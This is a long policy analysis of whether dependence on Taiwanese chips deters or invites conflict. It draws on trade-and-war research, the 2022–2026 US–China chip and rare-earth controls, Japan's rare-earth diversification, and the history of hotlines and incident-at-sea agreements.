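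RAND did not let the players choose war, so they could either accept China's demands or support Taiwan through what RAND thought could be a years-long depression. Dependence on Taiwan's chips therefore became a reason to abandon the island, the opposite of what the silicon shield theory predicts. RAND concluded that moving some production elsewhere would make the United States and its allies more willing to support Taiwan.

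Dependence on Taiwan's chips pushes outside countries towards whichever choice, fighting or giving in, is more likely to keep the chips coming. Suppose Taiwan's supply is worth 60 points to the United States. If the chance of keeping it is 50 per cent with intervention and 20 per cent without, the chips add 18 points to the case for fighting. If the chance is instead 10 per cent with fighting and 60 per cent with giving in, they add 30 points to the case for giving in. A second source that halves the value of Taiwan's supply halves both figures, which weakens deterrence in the first case and strengthens it in the second.

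The second case seems more realistic once a crisis has begun. A US congressional commission quoted by Defense Priorities says an uncontrolled shutdown can damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. Fighting near the fabs is therefore a poor way to save them. Before a crisis, though, chips may help persuade Congress to arm Taiwan, and that support could weaken as production moves elsewhere.

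The exercise cannot settle the matter, and RAND itself says that it "did not produce definitive results". No team played China, so the exercise could not show whether anything would deter Beijing. It also could not show whether chips would make the United States fight, because players could not choose war. There were no allied players, and RAND did not rerun the scenarios with production spread across several countries, so its claim about greater willingness to support Taiwan is an argument, not a result of the exercise. RAND finished the research in August 2022, when no leading-edge fab was operating in Arizona.

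### The years before the new plants are ready

RAND estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity to replace Taiwan's, and called even that optimistic. BCG put the minimum at three years and $350 billion. The United States will remain exposed at least until TSMC's American packaging plants open, but Beijing can already see American dependence declining. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China, meanwhile, will not have a working domestic EUV machine before 2030.

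During these years, Beijing would compare an attack now with what it expected from waiting. If it thought an attack would be worth +10 in a few years, because China was becoming self-sufficient or American interest was fading, it would have a good reason to wait, which would protect Taiwan for a time. But if Beijing expected the new plants to strengthen American support for the island, it might think it was losing its chance to ever achieve unification. If that made waiting worth −8, an attack worth −5 would look like the better option, even though the attack itself had become no more attractive. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's account of war, and Defense Priorities warns of the same danger from military build-ups, which could present Beijing with a closing window.

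The two main fears about spreading production therefore apply to different periods. The danger comes before the new plants open if they will eventually make Taiwan safer, and afterwards if they will make it less safe. China's incentive to attack before it is too late is probably weaker with fabs than with weapons, because the plants open one at a time over many years and Taiwan is still expanding too, so there is no particular month after which an attack would become hopeless. Defense Priorities recommends easing tensions with Beijing while building new supply.

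### Does trade prevent war?

The first part of the shield is a special case of an old idea, that countries avoid fighting their trading partners. Researchers have tested the idea on thousands of pairs of countries, with conflicting results. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) found fewer military disputes between countries that traded heavily with each other from 1950 to 1985. Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that close trading ties often went with more disputes from 1870 to 1938.

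Morelli and Sonno (2017) explain in *On Economic Interdependence and War* that part of the difference comes from how the studies measured trade. Oneal and Russett divided trade between two countries by GDP, while Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. If a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion and total trade of $100 billion, including $20 billion with its rival, its dependence on that rival is 2 per cent by the first measure and 20 per cent by the second. A fairly closed economy can therefore seem barely tied to a partner in one study and closely tied to it in the other. Barbieri also found that the risk was lower when the two countries depended on each other about equally.

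Researchers also disagree about whether trade reduces conflict or conflict reduces trade, since countries that expect to fight may stop trading beforehand. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied that neighbours and large countries both trade more and quarrel more, so studies of conflict must account for distance and size. When they did so, they again found that trade reduced conflict. Barbieri's studies have a similar weakness because they did not account for distance.

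### When other partners weaken the restraint

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, give a reason why more trade might not bring more peace. If two rivals trade with each other, both lose something by fighting. If they also trade with many other countries, each can turn to those partners instead and loses less from a war. Redundant chip supply has the same effect when a buyer adds suppliers outside the rival country.

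Their theory builds on Fearon's idea of private information. The chance that a dispute between two similar countries becomes a military conflict is roughly 1 − (d/V)², where d is the average share of its welfare that each would lose by fighting and V measures how much information is hidden from the other side. If V is 0.5 and d is 0.3, the chance is 64 per cent. If new trading partners reduce d to 0.2, the chance rises to 84 per cent.

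The theory requires a conflict to damage trade between the two opponents much more than their trade with everyone else, and in the data it does. Trade between the opponents fell more than 35 per cent below its normal level and took about 17 years to recover fully. Their imports from other countries fell by only about 5 per cent, and their exports to those countries showed no clear change.

The main test covers 1950 to 2000 and has 223,788 observations, each for one pair of countries in one year. Conflicts occurred in 1,223 of them, or 0.55 per cent. Most involved the use of force, 280 were only displays of force, and 134 were wars. The researchers used trade figures from four years earlier so a conflict could not affect the trade meant to explain it, and controlled for many other influences, including alliances, democracy and past conflicts. They then calculated how likely a conflict would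 have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The results for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart were as follows.

| Trade assumed for 2000 | Chance of conflict in the year |
|---|---|
| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with all other countries at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Growth in trade between neighbours made conflict slightly less likely, but growth in their trade with other countries raised the risk by more. Overall, the risk rose by about a fifth, from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent. It rose much less for countries 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart, and hardly at all for those farther apart.

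The link between trade with other countries and conflict is the more secure half of this result. It held in nearly every check, including one that compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. In that check, the peaceful effect of trade between the two countries disappeared. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig attribute this to poor trade records for countries that fight each other, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Morelli and Sonno got a clearer result by combining the two kinds of trade into one ratio, the share of two countries' imports that comes from each other. A higher share was associated with fewer conflicts. If two countries each import $100 billion, including $20 billion from the other, the share is 20 per cent. If each then imports another $80 billion from elsewhere, the share falls to 11 per cent, though trade between them hasn't changed.

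These findings apply better to China and Taiwan than to China and the United States, which are so far apart that the estimated effect is close to zero. They also may not hold for a large war, because in the theory, trade with other countries makes conflict more likely only if the war does little to disrupt that trade. Under typical estimates of how easily buyers can switch between countries' goods, if a war destroyed 35 per cent of a country's productive capacity, the effect would reverse once the country's costs of trading with the rest of the world rose by more than about 5 per cent. Most of the conflicts in the data were small, and third countries went on trading. A war over Taiwan would probably bring sanctions from several large economies and close major shipping routes, so China's trade with the rest of the world might become a reason for restraint.

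The theory also predicts that growing world trade makes small wars more likely but a war between two large coalitions less likely, since the members of each coalition would lose their trade with the other. Which prediction applies to a war over Taiwan depends on how many countries would join it.

### Expected trade and the 1941 comparison

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks that a government's choice between war and peace depends less on current trade than on the trade it expects in future. A dependent country has good reason to keep the peace if it expects to keep buying what it needs, but it may fight before it becomes weaker if it expects to be cut off. The main example in *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) is Japan, which depended on foreign oil and went to war after the American oil embargo of 1941. Copeland warns that China might attack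 if it believed Washington would cut it off from Taiwan's chips. At the time, he advised the United States to assure Beijing that China would continue to get those chips, though not the machines to make them.

Copeland examined 40 crises and wars involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. He judged that economic ties mattered in 30 of them and that his theory fitted 26 of those 30 (86.7 per cent). In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Benjamin Fordham objected that a list of crises and wars leaves out rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade kept them from fighting, Copeland's method would miss it, a selection effect that makes trade look less peaceful than it is. The cases can show that fear of a cutoff contributed to some wars, but not how often governments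 with the same fear stayed at peace.

The comparison with 1941 is also weak because Japan could hope to solve its shortage by seizing oilfields, whereas China could not solve a chip shortage by seizing fabs that need foreign machines and chemicals. Copeland himself notes that an invasion might destroy the plants. But expecting a cutoff still makes peace less valuable, even if war would not restore the supply. If China made enough chips of its own, it would fear a cutoff less and have less reason to attack out of desperation, but it would also lose less if it attacked for other reasons.

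### From total trade to a single product

Most of these studies add up trade by value, so $1 billion of soya beans counts the same as $1 billion of processors. This is badly misleading for chips. BCG's estimate of $490 billion in lost sales for device makers compares with $42 billion in lost revenue for the Taiwanese foundries, so a measure based on trade values would miss more than nine tenths of the combined loss. Pham and Scholten report that trade still deters conflict, but that this depends more on whether countries exchange goods they cannot replace than on how much they trade. That fits the chip industry well, though it is only one study in a large and divided literature.

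Martin, Mayer and Thoenig also assume that goods from different countries can partly replace one another. They note that their result might reverse for goods that buyers need in combination, such as the parts of a finished product. Chipmaking involves both kinds. An Arizona fab that makes the same processor as one in Taiwan reduces America's dependence on the island, because its chips can replace Taiwan's. Extra memory from South Korea can't replace Taiwanese processors, because an AI server needs both. A buyer with plenty of Korean memory that could get processors only from Taiwan would lose even more if Taiwan's fabs closed.

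## Do alternative suppliers keep trade restrictions from escalating?

Governments gain less from threatening a cutoff when buyers have a second supplier, so they may make fewer threats. Or they may make just as many, and the second supplier only limits the damage when they carry one out. The evidence for limited damage is better than the evidence for fewer threats. In at least one case since 2022, having an alternative made it easier for a government to restrict trade.

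### How a chokepoint becomes a threat

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain how states can use ordinary economic ties to coerce others. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or deny others access, which they call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers. After the September 2001 attacks, American agencies used its records to trace money to terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed it to cut off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare.

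Farrell and Newman add that to exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs legal control over it and domestic institutions suited to using it. China's handling of rare earths shows the difference such institutions make. In 2010 it stopped shipments to Japan without an announcement, which was crude and easy to deny. By 2025 it had a licensing system that let it withhold particular elements from particular buyers. Licensing also gives Beijing some of the panopticon effect, because applicants have to disclose who will use the material.

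### What a second supplier does to the bargain

A formula in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) shows why an alternative supplier weakens the threat of a cutoff. During a cutoff, shortages put political pressure (T) on the target's government, while exporters' lost sales put pressure (C) on the government that imposed it. If the two sides bargain on equal terms, the target makes a concession worth ½(T − C) to end the crisis.

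If T is 60 and C is 20, the concession is worth 20. If a second supplier lowers T to 30, the concession falls to 5. If T drops below 20, the side that started the crisis would have to make a concession to end it. The model also lets supplies fall by a certain share before any pressure builds, to represent a public that disapproves of giving in. A patient public therefore has much the same effect as a stockpile.

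The calculation assumes that both governments know T and C. A government that thinks T is 60 when it is 15 will start a dispute it cannot win. A second supplier can therefore prevent a threat only if the rival can see it, though one that the rival underestimates still limits the damage.

The first alternative source also matters far more than later ones. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it nears complete control of an input, so a supplier with 95 per cent has much more power than one with 85 per cent. They use a standard production function, in which losing suppliers that account for a share s of spending on an input multiplies its effective cost by (1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)), where e measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If e is 3, a cutoff makes the input 4.5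 times as expensive when the lost share is 95 per cent and 2.6 times when it is 85. Lowering the share from 60 per cent to 50 only reduces the multiple from 1.6 to 1.4. A government with a limited budget should therefore spend it on inputs that a rival controls almost completely, and can stop well short of self-sufficiency.

### When every country insures itself separately

The same paper's main result is less encouraging. In its model, a dominant country, the hegemon, supplies a shared system that works better the more countries use it, such as a payment system, but that system breaks up.

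1. Because everyone uses the hegemon's system, each country's home alternative is small and inferior.
2. The hegemon can threaten to exclude a user and demand almost everything that the user gains from the system.
3. Governments expect this, so they subsidise the home alternative and restrict use of the hegemon's system before any threat is made.
4. Each departure makes the shared system less useful to the countries that remain, a cost that the departing government has no reason to count.
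5. The remaining countries now have less to lose by leaving, so more of them go.

In a made-up example, ten countries share a system that is worth 10 points to each user for every country in it, so each gets 100. A home alternative is worth 40 to a country that relies on it fully and 20 to one that neglects it. The hegemon can therefore demand up to 80 points from a user that has neglected its alternative, leaving it with 20. Every country does better by leaving the system and getting 40, though each would have had 100 if none had feared coercion.

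Now suppose the hegemon promises never to take more than 30 per cent. Each country keeps 70 points by staying, so all ten stay and the hegemon collects 300 points instead of nothing. If five countries leave anyway, the system is worth only 50 points to each of the others. They keep 35 after the hegemon takes its share, less than the 40 they could have at home, so they leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this chain of departures a "fragmentation doom loop". They find that a hegemon can gain by limiting its own power to coerce, and they interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) as limits of this kind.

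In the paper's basic model, countries abandon the hegemon's system altogether, leaving them worse off than if no country could coerce the others. The paper acknowledges that this outcome is extreme and that the general version only tends towards it. The model also has just one hegemon, while the United States and China each control something the other needs. Targets in the model always accept the hegemon's terms, so the hegemon never has to carry out a threat. The model can explain why countries build their own chip plants, but not why two large powers cut each other off.

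### Chip and mineral controls, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred unlicensed sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls were effective because China depended on American technology and had no good substitute. China's hold over minerals did not deter Washington, perhaps because Beijing had not yet used it in this dispute. China complained to the WTO in December.

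In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. The operators could buy similar chips from Samsung and SK Hynix. These alternative suppliers did not prevent the restriction, and they made it easier for China to impose.

On 3 July 2023, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment, would need licences from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August. American dependence on the two metals had given China a way to retaliate, but the United States still tightened its chip controls in October, extending them to slower processors that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

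The two sides then began responding to each other faster. On 2 December 2024, Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day with a general ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The largest escalation came in 2025. President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April, and by mid-month the American rate on Chinese goods was 145 per cent and the Chinese rate on American goods 125 per cent. On 4 April, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The price of yttrium outside China at one point rose about 140-fold, and the prices of dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, rose to roughly four or five times their earlier level, according to figures from the consultancy Argus in ifeng's *日媒披露：日本一关键稀土进口，暴跌八成* (2026).

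In May the two governments cut the tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent. Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) attributes the American cut to China's mineral restrictions. The restrictions clearly mattered, but the tariffs were also hurting American importers, and the case for a truce would have been strong even without a rare-earth shortage.

The dispute escalated again within a few months. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. Washington also halved a separate 20 per cent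 tariff.

The Busan truce is probably the best example of dependence restraining both powers, but it did so only after each had shown how much harm it could do. In the formula above, neither side can extract anything when T and C are equal. Neither power had a second supplier ready, so the truce is not evidence that redundancy calms disputes. If anything, it suggests that a balance of vulnerability can calm them. If so, a country that ends its own dependence may feel freer to restart the dispute.

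The truce also left much of China's leverage in place. Exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven elements controlled since April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

### Nexperia and a missing packaging plant

The same escalation affected smaller countries. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Wingtech was already on the American blacklist, so the rule of 29 September threatened to cover Nexperia too. On 30 September, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

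Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging. Those wafers were therefore of little use to European carmakers. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers were likely to run out of stock long before they could test and approve the substitutes.

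The Chinese packaging plant also depended on European wafers, and in late October Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending them. This mutual dependence did not calm the dispute, at least at first, because it gave the Dutch side its own way to retaliate. After the Busan summit, China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

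A second packaging site, already approved by the carmakers, would have greatly reduced the damage. It might also have deterred the Chinese ban, but it could have made the Dutch government more willing to take control of the company. We cannot tell from this case which effect would have been stronger.

### A longer truce and a tighter chip rule

On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Busan truce, due to expire on 10 November, would be extended to 10 January 2027 so that the two governments could see whether "a bigger deal" was possible. He said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soya beans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to discuss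 tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods and that China arranged to buy American coal in 2027 and 2028. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry confirmed that its October 2025 mineral controls would stay suspended until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

A week later, on 16 November, the United States issued its rule requiring a licence to rent Chinese developers large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

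These overseas data centres had been an alternative supplier for Chinese AI developers. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Washington announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce an earlier rule on global chip sales, and that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips then went to data centres serving Chinese AI companies. These data centres reduced the damage from American controls, but they also gave Washington a reason to extend the controls to five more countries. Any second source that runs through a third country carries this risk if the restricting power still controls the underlying product.

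Beijing condemned the rule and reserved the right to retaliate, and US officials prepared for a response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Yet on 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. A Chinese trade researcher called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) also describes the extension as an attempt to avoid escalation.

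China's decision not to retaliate is consistent with its dependence on the United States, since retaliating would have put tariff cuts and chip purchases at risk. It may also have been saving its leverage. The new suspension ends on 27 January 2027, after two months rather than the previous one's full year, and the ban on sales to the American military remains in force. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, a two-month suspension does little to persuade other countries that they can safely remain dependent on China. American companies have little reason to count on it when deciding whether to finance a refinery that will operate for decades.

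### Japan after 2010

Japan has been trying to diversify its suppliers for longer than any other country. In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near disputed islands. Japan detained the captain, and China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan for two months. The dispute did not cause all of the shortage, because China had been cutting its export quotas every year since 2006, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

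Tatsuya Terazawa, then in charge of economic policy at Japan's trade ministry, put together a package of just over $1 billion to make Japan less vulnerable. In 2011 a government agency and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million in loans and equity to Lynas, an Australian miner that wanted to refine its ore in Malaysia. Davis and Notoya report in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* that the first large shipments arrived in 2012, after local opposition and lawsuits over radioactive waste had delayed the refinery for months.

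Lynas had a committed customer but still needed financial help. Japan had to ease the terms of its loan in 2016 to save the company from collapse, and restructured the loan again in 2019 in return for priority supply until 2038, according to Quartz. Sojitz's chief executive told Davis and Notoya that the cost gap with Chinese refiners was "absolutely unbridgeable" and that the business needed public support. The total cost is therefore higher than the original $1 billion, and there seems to be no good estimate of how much extra Japanese buyers have paid.

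By 2025 China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen from 90 per cent or more to between 60 and 70 per cent. Caixin Global (2026) reports 58 per cent for 2024. The share fell by roughly 2 percentage points a year. Under the formula used earlier, with e at 3, a fall from 90 to 60 per cent halves the cost of a complete cutoff, from 3.2 times the normal price to 1.6 times.

For some years, Japan also seemed to have become a less attractive target. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023), diversification had "arguably protected Japan" from another embargo, despite several diplomatic disputes with China. But on 6 January 2026, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan's forces might respond if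 China attacked Taiwan.

Chinese trade data showed no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan in the months after January, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium alloy from all countries in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent less than in the same period of 2024, and its imports of yttrium oxide fell by 74 per cent. Japan had diversified its supply more than any other country, but ifeng reports that China's exports of the seven controlled rare earths fell 51 per cent to Japan over the same six months, compared with 16 per cent worldwide.

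China's average share of Japan's imports had hidden this weakness. Lynas mostly produces light rare earths such as neodymium, but dysprosium and terbium are heavy ones, and Sojitz had added a heat-resistant magnet ingredient to its imports from Lynas only in October 2025. Japan had reduced its dependence where alternatives were easiest to find, so China applied pressure through the materials Japan still needed from it. China had also consolidated its rare-earth industry and reduced smuggling since 2010, according to Asia Times, which made its controls harder to evade.

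Diversification therefore did not stop China from acting against Japan again. It may still have had some deterrent effect, since China may have held back in earlier disputes, and Takaichi's remarks concerned an issue on which Beijing is unusually willing to accept economic losses. But the claim that Japan had protected itself from another embargo was too confident.

The case that alternative suppliers reduce the damage from trade restrictions is stronger. An Ernst & Young comparison cited by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that swings in mineral prices affected the European Union far more than Japan. In 2026 Japan could still get light rare earths from Lynas, and within weeks of the new controls it had arranged to reserve 75 per cent of the company's heavy rare-earth output for Japanese buyers. Still, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) report in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder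 as China keeps the spigot closed* that by July corporate filings suggested the shortages were beginning to affect the wider economy.

Alternative supplies may also have helped Japan hold out longer. In 2010 it released the captain within weeks. In July 2026, six months after the new controls, the dispute continued and China was still adding Japanese organisations to its export blacklist. Freeing a ship's captain is easier than retracting a statement about Taiwan, so supplies may not explain the difference. But if they did help Japan hold out, a second supplier can make a trade dispute last longer, even as it reduces the damage.

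Japanese officials now want other countries to share the cost. An official at the trade ministry told Davis and Notoya that if several governments commit to buying rare earths from outside China, refineries can grow larger and their prices should fall. Joint purchasing would also avoid much of the waste in Clayton and colleagues' model, in which each country builds its own small alternative. Terazawa, who proposed such cooperation to Washington during Trump's first term, wondered why it had not happened in the previous 15 years.

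## What have hotlines and incident agreements achieved in past crises?

A country can find a second supplier on its own, but it needs its rival to answer a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from endangering each other. The evidence for the rules is better than for the hotline. China has often refused American calls when Washington most wanted to talk.

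### What a direct line can do

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how some messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At one point Khrushchev replied over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. Kennedy's advisers also had to guess at Soviet intentions from two contradictory letters. Washington proposed a direct link that December, and it opened on 30 August 1963. It carried text by teletype because officials thought that live speech and translation would cause too many errors.

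A faster hotline shortens the time a government has to rely on guesses. If a stray missile will land in 20 minutes, an explanation that arrives in five might prevent retaliation, while a diplomatic cable the next morning would come too late. Recipients also know that a message on equipment reserved for heads of government carries their authority, whereas an ambassador may be working from old instructions. But a fast, authoritative message can still be false, so Fearon's objection to cheap talk still applies.

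Thomas Schelling, the American strategist who suggested such a link in 1958, also wanted one because rivals at war who can talk have many more limits on the fighting to choose from. Rivals can bargain silently, by holding back and watching whether the other side does the same, but they then tend to settle on limits that are obvious to both, such as a river or a ban on nuclear weapons.

Suppose two powers are fighting at sea, and both would rather stop than suffer more than 60 points of damage. Two limits are obvious: attacking nothing on land would hold the damage to 20 points, and using no nuclear weapons would allow up to 100. If a missile has already hit a port, the first limit has been broken, and the second allows more damage than either side would accept. By exchanging messages, they could agree to spare all other ports, which might hold the damage to 35 points. Such messages are more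 credible here than in a contest of resolve, because both sides lose if they misunderstand the limit. Each would still argue for a limit that favoured its own forces.

### The Six-Day War and after

The best-documented use of the hotline was in June 1967, when Israel fought its Arab neighbours and the superpowers backed opposite sides. Miller counts 20 messages between Washington and Moscow, which the US government has since declassified. In many, President Lyndon Johnson tried to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire.

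Researchers who advise donors on preventing catastrophes sorted the messages by purpose. They classed 85.7 per cent as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. These percentages correspond to 18, one and two messages out of a total of 21, which is one more than Miller counted. The categories describe the senders' aims, which may differ from the messages' effect on the receiver.

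They also give each message equal weight, although one threat can matter more than many reassurances. On 10 June, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take military action if Israel did not stop within hours, and that a clash between the superpowers could bring "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball thought the same exchange might have helped prevent a confrontation. Both could be right, since Kosygin's message raised the tension but also showed Johnson how close Moscow was to intervening. By then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so the crisis might have ended without any messages.

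Neither superpower used the line in the weeks before the war, when tension was building and they had more time to prevent it. Later presidents also used it to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the 1971 India-Pakistan war to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter claimed he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

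### Stray missiles and a missed alarm

There are few well-documented examples of hotlines being used after accidents, although accidents should be the easiest cases for them. On 28 December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the hotline to tell Washington that it had launched a missile by mistake, apparently towards Hamburg. The missile crashed in Finland. The story seems to come from a British tabloid of the time, which is weak evidence that Moscow sent the message and even weaker evidence that the message prevented retaliation.

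In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan reportedly prepared to strike back, but neither country is reported to have used the hotline between them. The crisis passed anyway, which shows that rivals can survive an accident without a call. But without one, Pakistani commanders had to judge for themselves whether a second missile was coming. India may have hesitated to call because admitting such a mistake is embarrassing and because officials needed time to establish what had happened.

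A hotline is less useful if nobody realises there is a misunderstanding. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise rehearsing the use of nuclear weapons, was cover for a real attack. There is no known hotline message about it. Washington had little reason to send a reassurance because it didn't know how alarmed Moscow was, and Moscow would have had to reveal its fear to ask for one. Advance notice of exercises suits this problem better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the alarm.

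### Why Beijing has not answered

In 1997, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up a hotline. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake but could not reach him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). They spoke on 14 May, about a week after the bombing, in a call Clinton had requested (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference*, 2000). The call probably did not go over the hotline, which seems never to have been used, according to Walker and Facini (2022) in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*.

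Beijing had reasons to delay. Chinese officials insisted that the attack was deliberate, and angry crowds were marching on the American embassy. The Foreign Ministry demanded an investigation and punishment for those responsible, and China suspended high-level military exchanges. Jiang would have found it hard to accept an apology before he could show the public any of these measures. Clinton had also apologised publicly on 10 May, so Beijing already knew the American explanation, and a faster line would not have made it more believable.

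On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them. "It is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone," said Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state. Beijing argued that American reconnaissance so close to its coast threatened its security. By that reasoning, the flight itself caused the collision, and a hotline that made such flights safer would encourage more of them.

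The same disagreement recurred in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China held large military exercises around the island and cancelled several sets of talks with the US military, including those on maritime safety. American officials complained that their calls went unanswered. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had created the tension and that communication required sincerity. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. American officials called it a surveillance craft, while China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The ministry then refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

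American officials regard a hotline as safety equipment that matters most when relations are at their worst. In each of these cases, Beijing treated communication as part of the relationship and withheld it to show displeasure. Another, simpler reason may be that a Chinese officer needs a position to state before picking up the phone, and the leadership may take days to agree on one. That would explain the slow replies in 1999 and 2001, but not the public refusal in 2023.

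Some Chinese analysts favour crisis measures. Ge, a Chinese military officer, argues in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War* that Beijing should pursue them with Washington as relations worsen. Ge recommends private channels and roughly equal concessions, and wants the two countries to build trust first by cooperating in other areas. Washington usually wants a hotline before trust is established, because it sees low trust as the reason to have one.

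### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s Soviet and American crews regularly harassed each other at sea. They aimed guns and missile launchers at each other's ships, flew low over them and cut across their paths. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying close to the aircraft carrier Essex, killing the bomber's crew. Washington proposed talks in 1968. Moscow agreed in 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

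The agreement's rules are simple. Ships must keep well clear of each other and stay out of the other side's formations. Captains and pilots may not simulate attacks, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Ships in sight of each other must also use standard signals, for example to show that submarines are exercising below (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side gives notice, usually three to five days in advance, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 the two sides added a ban on simulated attacks against civilian ships.

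A typical violation might begin when a carrier turns into the wind to launch aircraft and signals that it is operating them. It has to hold its course during the launch, so a destroyer that crosses its bow can force it to abandon the launch or risk a collision. If the destroyer comes too close despite the signal, the carrier's crew photograph it and save their navigation records, and their navy complains through the naval attaché at the other country's embassy. The other navy investigates, and the two navies discuss the case at their next annual meeting without any head of government having to get involved.

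Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, attributes the INCSEA agreement's success partly to the privacy of its meetings. Naval officers ran them, shared a professional vocabulary and had no audience to impress. Both navies also wanted to protect expensive ships, and photographs made violations hard to deny.

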